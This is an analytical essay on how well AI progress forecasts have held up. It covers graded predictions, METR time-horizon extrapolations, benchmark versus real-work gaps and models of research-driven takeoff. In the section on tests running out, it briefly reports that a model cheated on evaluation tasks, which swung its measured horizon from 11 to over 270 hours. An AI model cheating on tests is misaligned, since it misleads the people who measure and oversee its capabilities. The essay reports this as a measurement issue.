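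Some people were too optimistic even about mathematics. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a model from one OpenAI series would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but if the September proof holds, he was wrong by less than a year, while the researchers' median was wrong by nearly three decades. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the same review rates as mostly false.

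### Deployment has a mixed record

People who work in AI have often expected its effects to come sooner than they did. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals kept training and hiring them. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none in service by the end of that year.

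Forecasters recently underestimated AI companies' revenue, so their errors don't fit a pattern of underestimating test scores and overestimating everything that depends on customers. Epoch's table shows that even very bullish forecasters expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. One reason was that the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Forecasters also underestimated growth. Revenue grew almost fivefold, while tripling in a year was at the high end of what they assumed and would have brought even the correct starting figure to only $19.2 billion.

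Superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI again the next year. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. He also notes that AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but most forecasters had expected 4%. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

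Public opinion moved more slowly than forecasters expected. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem was about three times the actual share. The AI Futures Project also expected public concern to come sooner than it did, which Lifland and colleagues called their biggest predictive error.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Together with the robotaxi forecasts, this suggests that people may expect too much of technologies that need new equipment and permits. An AI company, by contrast, can sell a better model through an app its customers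 already have. This explanation is a guess from a handful of cases, but it is a reason not to apply the record on revenue to robots or factories.

### How the forecasters graded AI 2027

*AI 2027* contained enough numbers to check. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo compared their predictions with what had happened. They estimated that, overall, the measures were rising at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

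The individual results vary widely. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was expected to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. AI's effect on the speed of software research was also behind the forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

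The overall figure depends heavily on how the results are combined. Averaging within categories such as revenue and computing power, and then across categories, gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought would otherwise count for too much.

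One of the results is ambiguous because of an incorrectly drawn line on a graph in the original publication. METR's 80% time horizon was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published line. A reader would use 0.66 to judge the forecast as published and 1.04 to test the model.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise and got 70% to 90%, which Kokotajlo summarised as about 75%. They had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the result doesn't establish that the world was catching up with the scenario. Leaving out SWE-bench Verified, which was among the worst misses in the first grading, would raise the average even if nothing else had changed.

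Either figure is impressive for such a detailed scenario, and Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. But so far the authors have mostly graded the part in which existing trends continue. The scenario's most important claim is that progress speeds up sharply once AI takes over research, and a good score for 2025 is little evidence of whether this will happen.

Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which covers each year from 2022. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions, of which 19 were totally correct, nine were partly correct or ambiguous, and seven were totally incorrect. The share that were totally correct fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024.

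Grading forecasts involves a lot of judgement. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, counts three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as undecided. A stricter grader might not credit a prediction until its outcome is known. The annual State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the US labs on a major leaderboard, and it counts this as a hit because one led a web development ranking, while acknowledging that this wasn't an overall lead. People also revisit old forecasts more often if they turned out well, so Kokotajlo's is probably much better than a typical forecast from 2021.

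### Dates have moved in both directions

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will be able to do everything people can, but it is possible to check how stable such forecasts have been. These are the dates by which AI researchers gave even odds in each round of Grace's survey:

| Survey | AI can do every task | AI can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
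| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 dates come from Alexander, the next two rows follow from figures in Sarma and colleagues, and the last row comes from Portfolio. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for every task barely changed, while the date for every occupation shifted 26 years further into the future. In the 2023 survey, the occupation date was 48 years earlier than in 2022. Few discoveries could justify both changes, so much of the movement probably comes from respondents who had no settled view.

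Alexander also compared the first two surveys' forecasts of 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. By his count in 2023, researchers surveyed in 2016 had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Those surveyed in 2022 had predicted all nine that had happened by then too late. Eight of the nine happened before the date by which the researchers had given them even a 10% chance, and some had happened before anyone filled in the survey. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

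Alexander suspects that researchers mostly choose a length of time that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten years for tasks that sound moderately hard, no matter what year they are asked. This worked in 2016, when such tasks were about that far away, but failed in 2022. He mentions Platt's Law, a joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away.

A forecast can still be rational if its predicted date keeps moving later. If an event has the same 2.3% chance of happening every year, there is always about a 50% chance that it will happen within the next 30 years, however long people have already waited. But this doesn't excuse the 2022 researchers' forecasts, because they could have checked what AI could already do.

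Metaculus forecasts have also moved in both directions. The forecast for its easier question about general AI started at 2055, dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, and then rose by about 15 years. It fell even further in April 2022, when Google published results that mainly confirmed what many people already believed about larger models. Alexander admires the site's users but found this record unimpressive.

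Revisions on LEAP have been smaller. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, then did so again nine months later. The second time, 15% raised their estimate by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

### How much a run of misses can show

Panels' repeated underestimates of AI are weaker evidence for moving forecast dates earlier than they may seem, because the misses are not independent. A single change can make many forecasts wrong at once. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one. The faster trend continued, and scores in mathematics and programming beat his forecasts.

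Suppose the errors on n questions are equally variable, and each pair has correlation ρ. The average error is then as uncertain as the average of m independent errors, where

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.3, m is 50/(1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 3. Adding more questions hardly helps, since m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the correlation for AI forecasts. A correlation of zero, though, is very implausible.

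Suppose, for example, that over 50 questions progress took on average half as long as a panel had forecast, and that individual errors typically varied around that average by a factor of two either way. Applying this correction to LEAP's median of 2050 would halve the remaining 24 years and give 2038. If the 50 errors were independent, the 95% range for the corrected date would run from about 2036 to 2041. If they were so correlated that they amounted to only three independent observations, it would run from about 2032 to 2052, which includes the panel's original date. Both ranges also assume that a panel makes the same kind of error about AGI as about benchmarks.

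The timing of the scoring also exaggerates how much the forecasts underestimated progress. Because a best score can only rise, a forecast that is too low can fail before the deadline, but one that is too high can't. When Todd was writing in October, every forecast for the end of 2026 that was too low might already have failed, while those that were too high were still open. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, which he thought might prove too optimistic, was also still open. Scoring all the forecasts again in January would be fairer.

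There is still good evidence that these panels have underestimated progress on benchmarks. The Institute's forecasters did so in 2022 and again in 2025, with different questions and partly different people. Anyone using LEAP's median to predict next year's benchmark scores should probably go somewhat higher. But AI Digest's more bullish respondents were close on several benchmarks and too high on one, so it would be a mistake to adjust every forecast in the same way. Forecasters also learn. Todd says he corrected his approach at the end of 2025, so adjusting his current forecasts toward faster progress because of his earlier errors would correct for them twice.

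Alexander gives another reason to be cautious about adjusting a pooled forecast for bias. People who expect AI soon say that experts are biased towards the status quo, people who expect it late say that experts fall for hype, and each side is sure that only the other is biased. He argues that someone who adjusts the forecast on those grounds is replacing hundreds of people's judgement about possible errors with one quick guess. This argument is strong when nobody has measured the bias, but weaker when the forecasters' own record shows a consistent error.

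### How accuracy falls with range

Nearly all of the scored forecasts looked ahead three years or less, but most people want to know about later events. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock reported that political experts' accuracy in his earlier research declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so.

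Tetlock and colleagues later reported less discouraging results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time where specialists had no advantage. But Tetlock's team deliberately chose things that rarely change, which gave long-range forecasters a better chance than they would have with AI, which has changed a great deal in just three years.

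Accuracy on short-range questions also seems to be a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Epoch found much the same in AI Digest's survey. Respondents who expected machines to match people at everything by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Some people have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, and a year of test scores can count against that view. Others have long timelines because they think benchmarks reveal little about real work, which the scores don't test.

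More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

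## How errors in a trend become errors in a date

Forecasts based on judgement are slow to check, and their errors are hard to trace because forecasters rarely write down everything a forecast depends on. A date found by extending the trend in time horizons depends on only three numbers, so anyone can work out how much an error in each would change the date.

Let H₀ be the best horizon today, H* the horizon that AI needs to reach some milestone, and D the doubling time. Reaching H* takes n = log₂(H*/H₀) doublings, so the time remaining is

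T = D × log₂(H*/H₀)

Suppose H₀ is 16 hours, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and the milestone is a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, so the horizon must double about seven more times. This would take 1.7 years at METR's doubling time since 2024 (89 days) and 3.7 years at its doubling time since 2019 (196 days). The table adds METR's doubling time since 2023 and two other milestones.

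| Required horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At 131 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |

People who accept every one of METR's measurements can therefore still disagree about whether the milestone is 0.8 or 4.6 years away.

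An error in either horizon shifts the date by the same amount however far away the milestone is, but the effect of an error in D grows with the number of doublings. If D is off by 10 days, the date will be off by 70 days after seven doublings and by 140 days after fourteen.

### Which of the three numbers data can narrow

Harder tests would narrow the range for H₀, and results from more models over more years would narrow the range for D. But nobody has yet seen the milestone used to define H*, so no test of today's models can show whether a company could do without its software engineers once AI had a one-month horizon or would need to wait for a three-year horizon.

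If the errors are small and independent, the standard deviation of the date is roughly

s = √[(n × s_D)² + (D × s₀)² + (D × s*)²]

where s_D is the standard deviation of the doubling time, and s₀ and s* are the standard deviations of the two horizons, measured in doublings. METR's 131-day doubling time has an interval of 107 to 161 days. For Claude Mythos Preview's horizon, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Suppose that a forecaster is also 95% sure that H* lies between a work-month and three work-years. For a milestone of about one work-year, the three terms are then 96 days for D, 90 days for H₀ and 173 days for H*, which combine to 217 days. If METR could measure D and H₀ perfectly, the total would fall only to 173 days, a reduction of one-fifth.

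This understates the uncertainty about D, because METR calculated its interval assuming that 2023 is the right year to start the trend. More data will eventually reduce that uncertainty, but H* will remain a judgement until the milestone is close.

Kokotajlo's revision of April 2026 shows how much such a judgement can matter. He shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four and cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. The best 80% horizon was then about 1.5 hours. By the simple formula, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 18 months, and the lower requirement by another six. The doubling time came mostly from METR's data, but the requirement was his own judgement. (His median actually moved by about 18 months in total, because his model is more complicated than the formula.)

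The AI Futures Project switched to coding uplift partly to avoid this problem, since its forecasters are much less uncertain about how much uplift an Automated Coder implies. But uplift is hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on how long a task takes.

### If each doubling takes less time than the last

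The formula assumes that D stays constant. Suppose instead that every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes D, the second 0.9D and the third 0.81D. Infinitely many of them take

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = D/(1 − 0.9) = 10D

The horizon would therefore pass every finite length within ten times the first doubling time. That is 2.4 years if the first doubling takes 89 days, and 5.4 years if it takes 196 days. Forecasters call such growth superexponential.

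An infinite horizon would only mean that AI no longer did worse on longer tasks. People are a bit like this. Someone who can run a six-month project can usually run a year-long one, because most of the skills are the same. AI may also shorten the doublings by speeding up research. Neither reason implies that the reduction will be 10%, or that it will be the same each time.

Superexponential growth makes H* less important. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the seven doublings to a work-year take 5.2D instead of 7D, and reaching three work-years takes only another 0.7D. But the date also depends on a fourth number, the rate at which the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10% less, infinitely many doublings take 20D instead of 10D. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, warns that small changes in how fast an exponential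 accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

A forecaster can't learn this fourth number quickly. If D is four months, the horizon doubles three times in a year at a constant doubling time, and 3.4 times if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After that year, the faster curve's horizon is about 30% longer. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a more than sixfold range, so a forecaster could not distinguish the two curves using one year's results.

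Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Superexponential growth could produce this sequence, but a single change of pace would produce much the same one, and Epoch found that two straight lines fitted its data well. The two explanations imply very different dates because the doubling time keeps falling under superexponential growth but stays at its new value after a single change.

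A single result is easy to misread, as an exchange on the forum LessWrong showed in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for the previous best models. A reader replied that this seemed strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of that year. The curve was too fast, and it was probably the one that the AI Futures Project later admitted it had drawn incorrectly. But by May 2026, METR had published a figure of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That is seven times GPT-5's original figure, although part of the increase came from METR's change of tasks.

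In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, published the most dramatic extrapolation so far. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the acceleration will compound.

### When the tests run out

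All of these calculations need a reliable H₀, but METR's tasks could no longer provide one above 16 hours. Metavert reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, so solving one more raises a model's success rate on those five by 20 percentage points.

The choice of how to score cheating has moved the implied date more than any other single scoring choice. In June 2026, METR's time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have completed the tasks without cheating. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, which shifts the date by 1.1 years if each doubling takes 89 days and by 2.5 years if each takes 196.

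The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's intervals had long been too wide to distinguish one model from the next, though it accepts that the trend is visible over several years. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) was obviously more capable than GPT-4 (March 2023), yet their intervals overlap substantially. The post somewhat overstates the problem, because two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. METR gives different models the same tasks, so if the set happens to be too easy, both horizons will be too high and the difference between them will be more accurate than either. But anyone who takes H₀ from a single model is relying on that model's own horizon, so the full width of its interval applies.

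METR needs more tasks, because running each model more often on the existing ones would not help much. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt at about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%, so a sixth attempt at a task usually gives the same result as the first five.

Nguyen and Fithian also tested METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They let the line bend, fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. The bent line predicted better than the straight one on all 12 of their measures. For some models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, it gave estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. Those intervals account for the limited number of tasks but not for a curve of the wrong shape, the kind of structural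 error Thompson and Smith warned about.

The shape matters most beyond about 30 hours, where there were no tasks to test it on and a work-year is still six doublings away. If progress continues at 131 days per doubling up to 30 hours and difficulty then rises at the same rate as before, AI reaches a work-year in 2.5 years. It takes 1.4 years if difficulty rises half as fast beyond that point, and 4.7 years if it rises twice as fast. The existing measurements fit all three cases equally well.

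METR's newest results, from the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026, reportedly put the best horizon at about 40 hours, or one work-week, and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, the formula gives April 2027 for a work-month, May 2028 for a work-year and November 2028 for three work-years. Better data have made the starting horizon H₀ more believable, but the choice of target horizon H* still moves the date by about a year and a half.

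These results cover public models, and companies usually have better ones in-house. If the best internal model is one doubling ahead, every predicted date is one doubling time too late. Leaving out internal models may also distort the estimated rate of progress. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), says someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation. METR also says it sometimes measures models late or skips them, so its best published horizon may not be the best one available.

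The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tests. He was not surprised that models do worse on them, and he thinks researchers need to do much more of this work. It is still unclear how far a horizon measured on tasks that a program can mark applies to other work.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

OpenAI and Google have published success rates for agents on tasks that their own staff give them. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) used these figures to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons estimated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI. People had expected a gap of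 at most tenfold, because METR's human times are too long for specialists.

The gap's effect on a forecast date depends on whether the gap stays the same size. A constant 33-fold gap delays the date by about five doublings, which is 1.2 years if each doubling takes 89 days and 2.7 years if each takes 196. Naam acknowledges that even a 100-fold gap would add only seven doublings. The forecasts may already account for some of the gap. Kokotajlo required a one-year horizon for an Automated Coder although few programming tasks take anyone a year, presumably in part because he expected benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones. Adding five doublings to his date would then count at least some of the gap twice.

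A growing gap would be more serious, because it would mean D is longer for real work. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks, which imply a doubling about every three to five months. Both can be true if agents have improved much more on long tasks than on short ones.

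A rough calculation suggests that they have. Taking 2.8 hours as typical of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks and 5.7 hours as typical of its four-to-eight-hour tasks, and drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's pair of success rates, gives these horizons:

| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
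| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are rough, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones it was drawn through, but October's is close to Naam's estimate. Which row matters depends on how people use the agents. A company that can cheaply check the work and discard failures may care more about the 50% horizon. One that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs 80% or better and, on this evidence, will have to wait much longer.

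However, an 80% horizon is very sensitive to faults unrelated to an agent's ability, such as impossible tasks. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it must succeed at all the others. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says that the uncertainty about it does not change his conclusions much.

The tasks also change from month to month. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that staff may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. The success rates understate progress if staff moved on to harder tasks, but overstate it if staff learned what agents are good at and stopped giving them other tasks.

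The mix of tasks matters because success depends on the kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. With differences this large, task length alone can't be a very good guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite research by Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI's success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If so, there may be no single time horizon to extrapolate outside software.

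More evidence for Naam's view comes from Epoch, which publishes one of the indexes he criticises people for extrapolating. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. A model below that standard could still save an employee a lot of time.

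Naam has good evidence that benchmark horizons are much longer than the real tasks people can safely hand over to AI today. He has much less evidence about how fast the length of those tasks is growing, because his comparison covers one company for four months and the result depends on the success rate he chose. Anyone using METR's trend to predict when research will be automated should treat the doubling time for real work as a separate and poorly known number.

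### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since it published *AI 2027*, and the revisions show how these errors affect forecast dates in practice. News reports often conflate different milestones and forecasters, which makes the changes look more erratic than they were. The table lists them separately and covers two milestones, the Automated Coder and the later Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could take over AI research from the best human researchers.

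| Published | Milestone | Forecast by | Old median | New median | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automated Coder | Model behind *AI 2027* | None | 2027 | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Replacement model | 2027 | May 2031 | Less help expected from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons, new models, lower required horizon |
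| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, new models |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | 2027 | METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic |
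| November 2026 | SAR | Lifland | About 2030 | 2027 | METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic |

The change in December 2025 was the largest. AI Futures Project readers discussed it as a shift in the median from 2027 to 2031, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes it as a delay of about three to five years. These results came from models, and the forecasters then adjusted them. Shortly afterwards, Kokotajlo's own median for an Automated Coder was late 2029. Someone who compares the model's 2031 with his 2028 a few months later will therefore think he moved his forecast by three years, when he moved it by about a year and a half.

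Even within the first forecast, FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write it, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters expected. Superhuman coders are a milestone much like the Automated Coder.

Isshiki, the editor of a Japanese technology site, attributed the December delay to the new model's treatment of shortages of electricity, chips and data centres. The project itself mainly attributed it to having overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the forecasters to conclude that AI was already speeding up research far more than their newer model implied, and they moved their dates earlier.

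Such changes can show both that forecasters respond to evidence and that their dates were never precise. The April revision followed directly from new measurements, and a forecaster who ignored METR's results would be worse. It is also reassuring that the forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, because if the direction of the next revision were predictable, they should already have made it.

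A calibrated forecaster can make large revisions, but not often. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. SAR is a harder milestone, so suppose he gave it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. By November, he thought SAR was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. If he is calibrated, about ten of every 100 events to which he gives a 10% chance should happen. If he later raised more than 20 of those 100 to 50%, more than ten would have to happen. He should therefore raise a 10% chance to 50% at most one time in five.

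By the same reasoning, the surprise about AI's speed-up was more unusual. Its prior chance was below 4%, and Lifland and colleagues should come to think something that unlikely is more likely than not at most 8% of the time. This counts only slightly against the model, because a model that makes many predictions will sometimes give a low chance to something that later looks likely.

A longer series of revisions can be tested with a general rule. If a forecaster is calibrated, the squared changes in their probability p should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), which measures how unsure they are. For a forecaster who moves from 50% to 20% and then to 60%, the squared changes add up to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. That is as much as a calibrated forecaster who started at 50% should move, on average, by the time the answer is known, yet p(1 − p) has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. One such series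 could be bad luck, but a pattern of them would mean that the forecaster overreacts to news.

Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that forecasters reacted too slowly. He notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that AI was speeding up its progress at least 1.5-fold. In his view, anyone who needed METR to confirm this had made a mistake earlier. That is partly fair, but forecasters had good reason to discount a company's claims about its own products until outsiders had looked at the evidence. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

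Some changes in forecasts have little to do with evidence. In the discussion beneath the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one forecaster placed his own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. He then looked more closely at his numbers and, without any new evidence, decided this was wrong and moved to slightly longer timelines. He added that his views were not very stable on reflection. Most forecasters' views are probably somewhat unstable in this way, and publishing a date to the month hides that.

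The November forecast also shows how far dates can differ when the forecasters and the evidence are the same. Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways. Their main model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate for November, gave a median of February 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating its employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but the forecast was made in November 2026, so the earliest date left about three months to prepare and the latest left more than a year and a half.

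## Whether the timing of takeoff can be forecast

AI that can take over research could arrive in 2027 without causing a takeoff that year. It would add much more research effort, but improvements tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on which effect is stronger, and growth economists have a simple model for comparing them.

### The feedback model

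Let A stand for software efficiency, which is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let R stand for research effort. The model gives the growth rate of A as

g = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as much research only doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time A doubles.

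While people do the research, R depends mostly on hiring. Once AI does all of it, a company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R then grows in proportion to A, and the formula becomes (with a new constant)

g = k × A^(λ − β)

The outcome now depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down, even though AI is doing all the research and getting better at it. When β is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, which gives these results:

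| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, as a multiple of the first | Ten doublings if the first takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52% longer | 122 | 41 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 | 6.7 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 | 1.9 years |
| 3.6 | 84% shorter | 1.2 | 5 months |

It would be hard to estimate r from early data. If the first doubling takes four months, software becomes about 12 times as efficient in the first year when r is 1.2, and about six times as efficient when r is 0.8. A factor of two is easy to miss in something as hard to measure as software efficiency. By the end of the second year, efficiency has doubled 10.8 times when r is 1.2 and 4.6 times when r is 0.8. That difference would be obvious, but by then most of the takeoff that people wanted to forecast has already happened.

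### What r might be

If research effort grows at a steady rate, the model implies that growth in A will settle at r times that rate. Researchers can therefore estimate r by comparing how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew.

Estimates of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, depend heavily on what counts as effort. Suppose an AI company's software doubles in efficiency every year while its research staff grows by 50% a year. If effort means staff alone, r is ln 2/ln 1.5, or 1.7. But the company has also been buying more chips to run experiments. If effort including those chips grew by 150% a year, r is only 0.76. The same history can therefore imply an accelerating takeoff (r above 1) or a fading one (r below 1).

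*Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) puts r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of its development, and above 1 for computer vision. Neither is much like a language model. For AI that does AI research, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, 2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

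The ends of this range are the outer rows of the table, so ten doublings could take anywhere from five months to 41 years. If every part of the range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r is above 1, and so that progress would accelerate at all, is 58%, only slightly better than even. r also would not stay the same forever, because software can't become infinitely efficient, and r must fall below 1 as software approaches its limit, whatever that is.

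### What might hold AI researchers back

In its simplest form, the model treats research as a single input, but AI research needs both ideas and experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

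If progress scales with labour to the power 0.55, a tenfold increase in labour alone speeds it up only 3.5-fold. If AI multiplies labour while the supply of chips stays fixed, the feedback acts only through labour, and r falls to 0.55 of its former value. An r of 1.2 becomes 0.66, and growth slows down. Growth would keep accelerating only if the original r were above 1.8, unless that estimate already allowed for the fixed supply of chips.

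The formula may even be too generous, because in it more labour can always make up for fewer chips. A million AI researchers waiting for one cluster to become free can't do much more than a thousand could. But AI researchers might find ways to learn the same things from smaller experiments.

Research judgement could also be a bottleneck. Suppose choosing which experiments are worth running takes a fifth of a researcher's time, and AI can't do it. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would go only five times as fast. Data are another limit, at least for some abilities. A model that is learning to run six-month projects may need feedback from projects that last that long.

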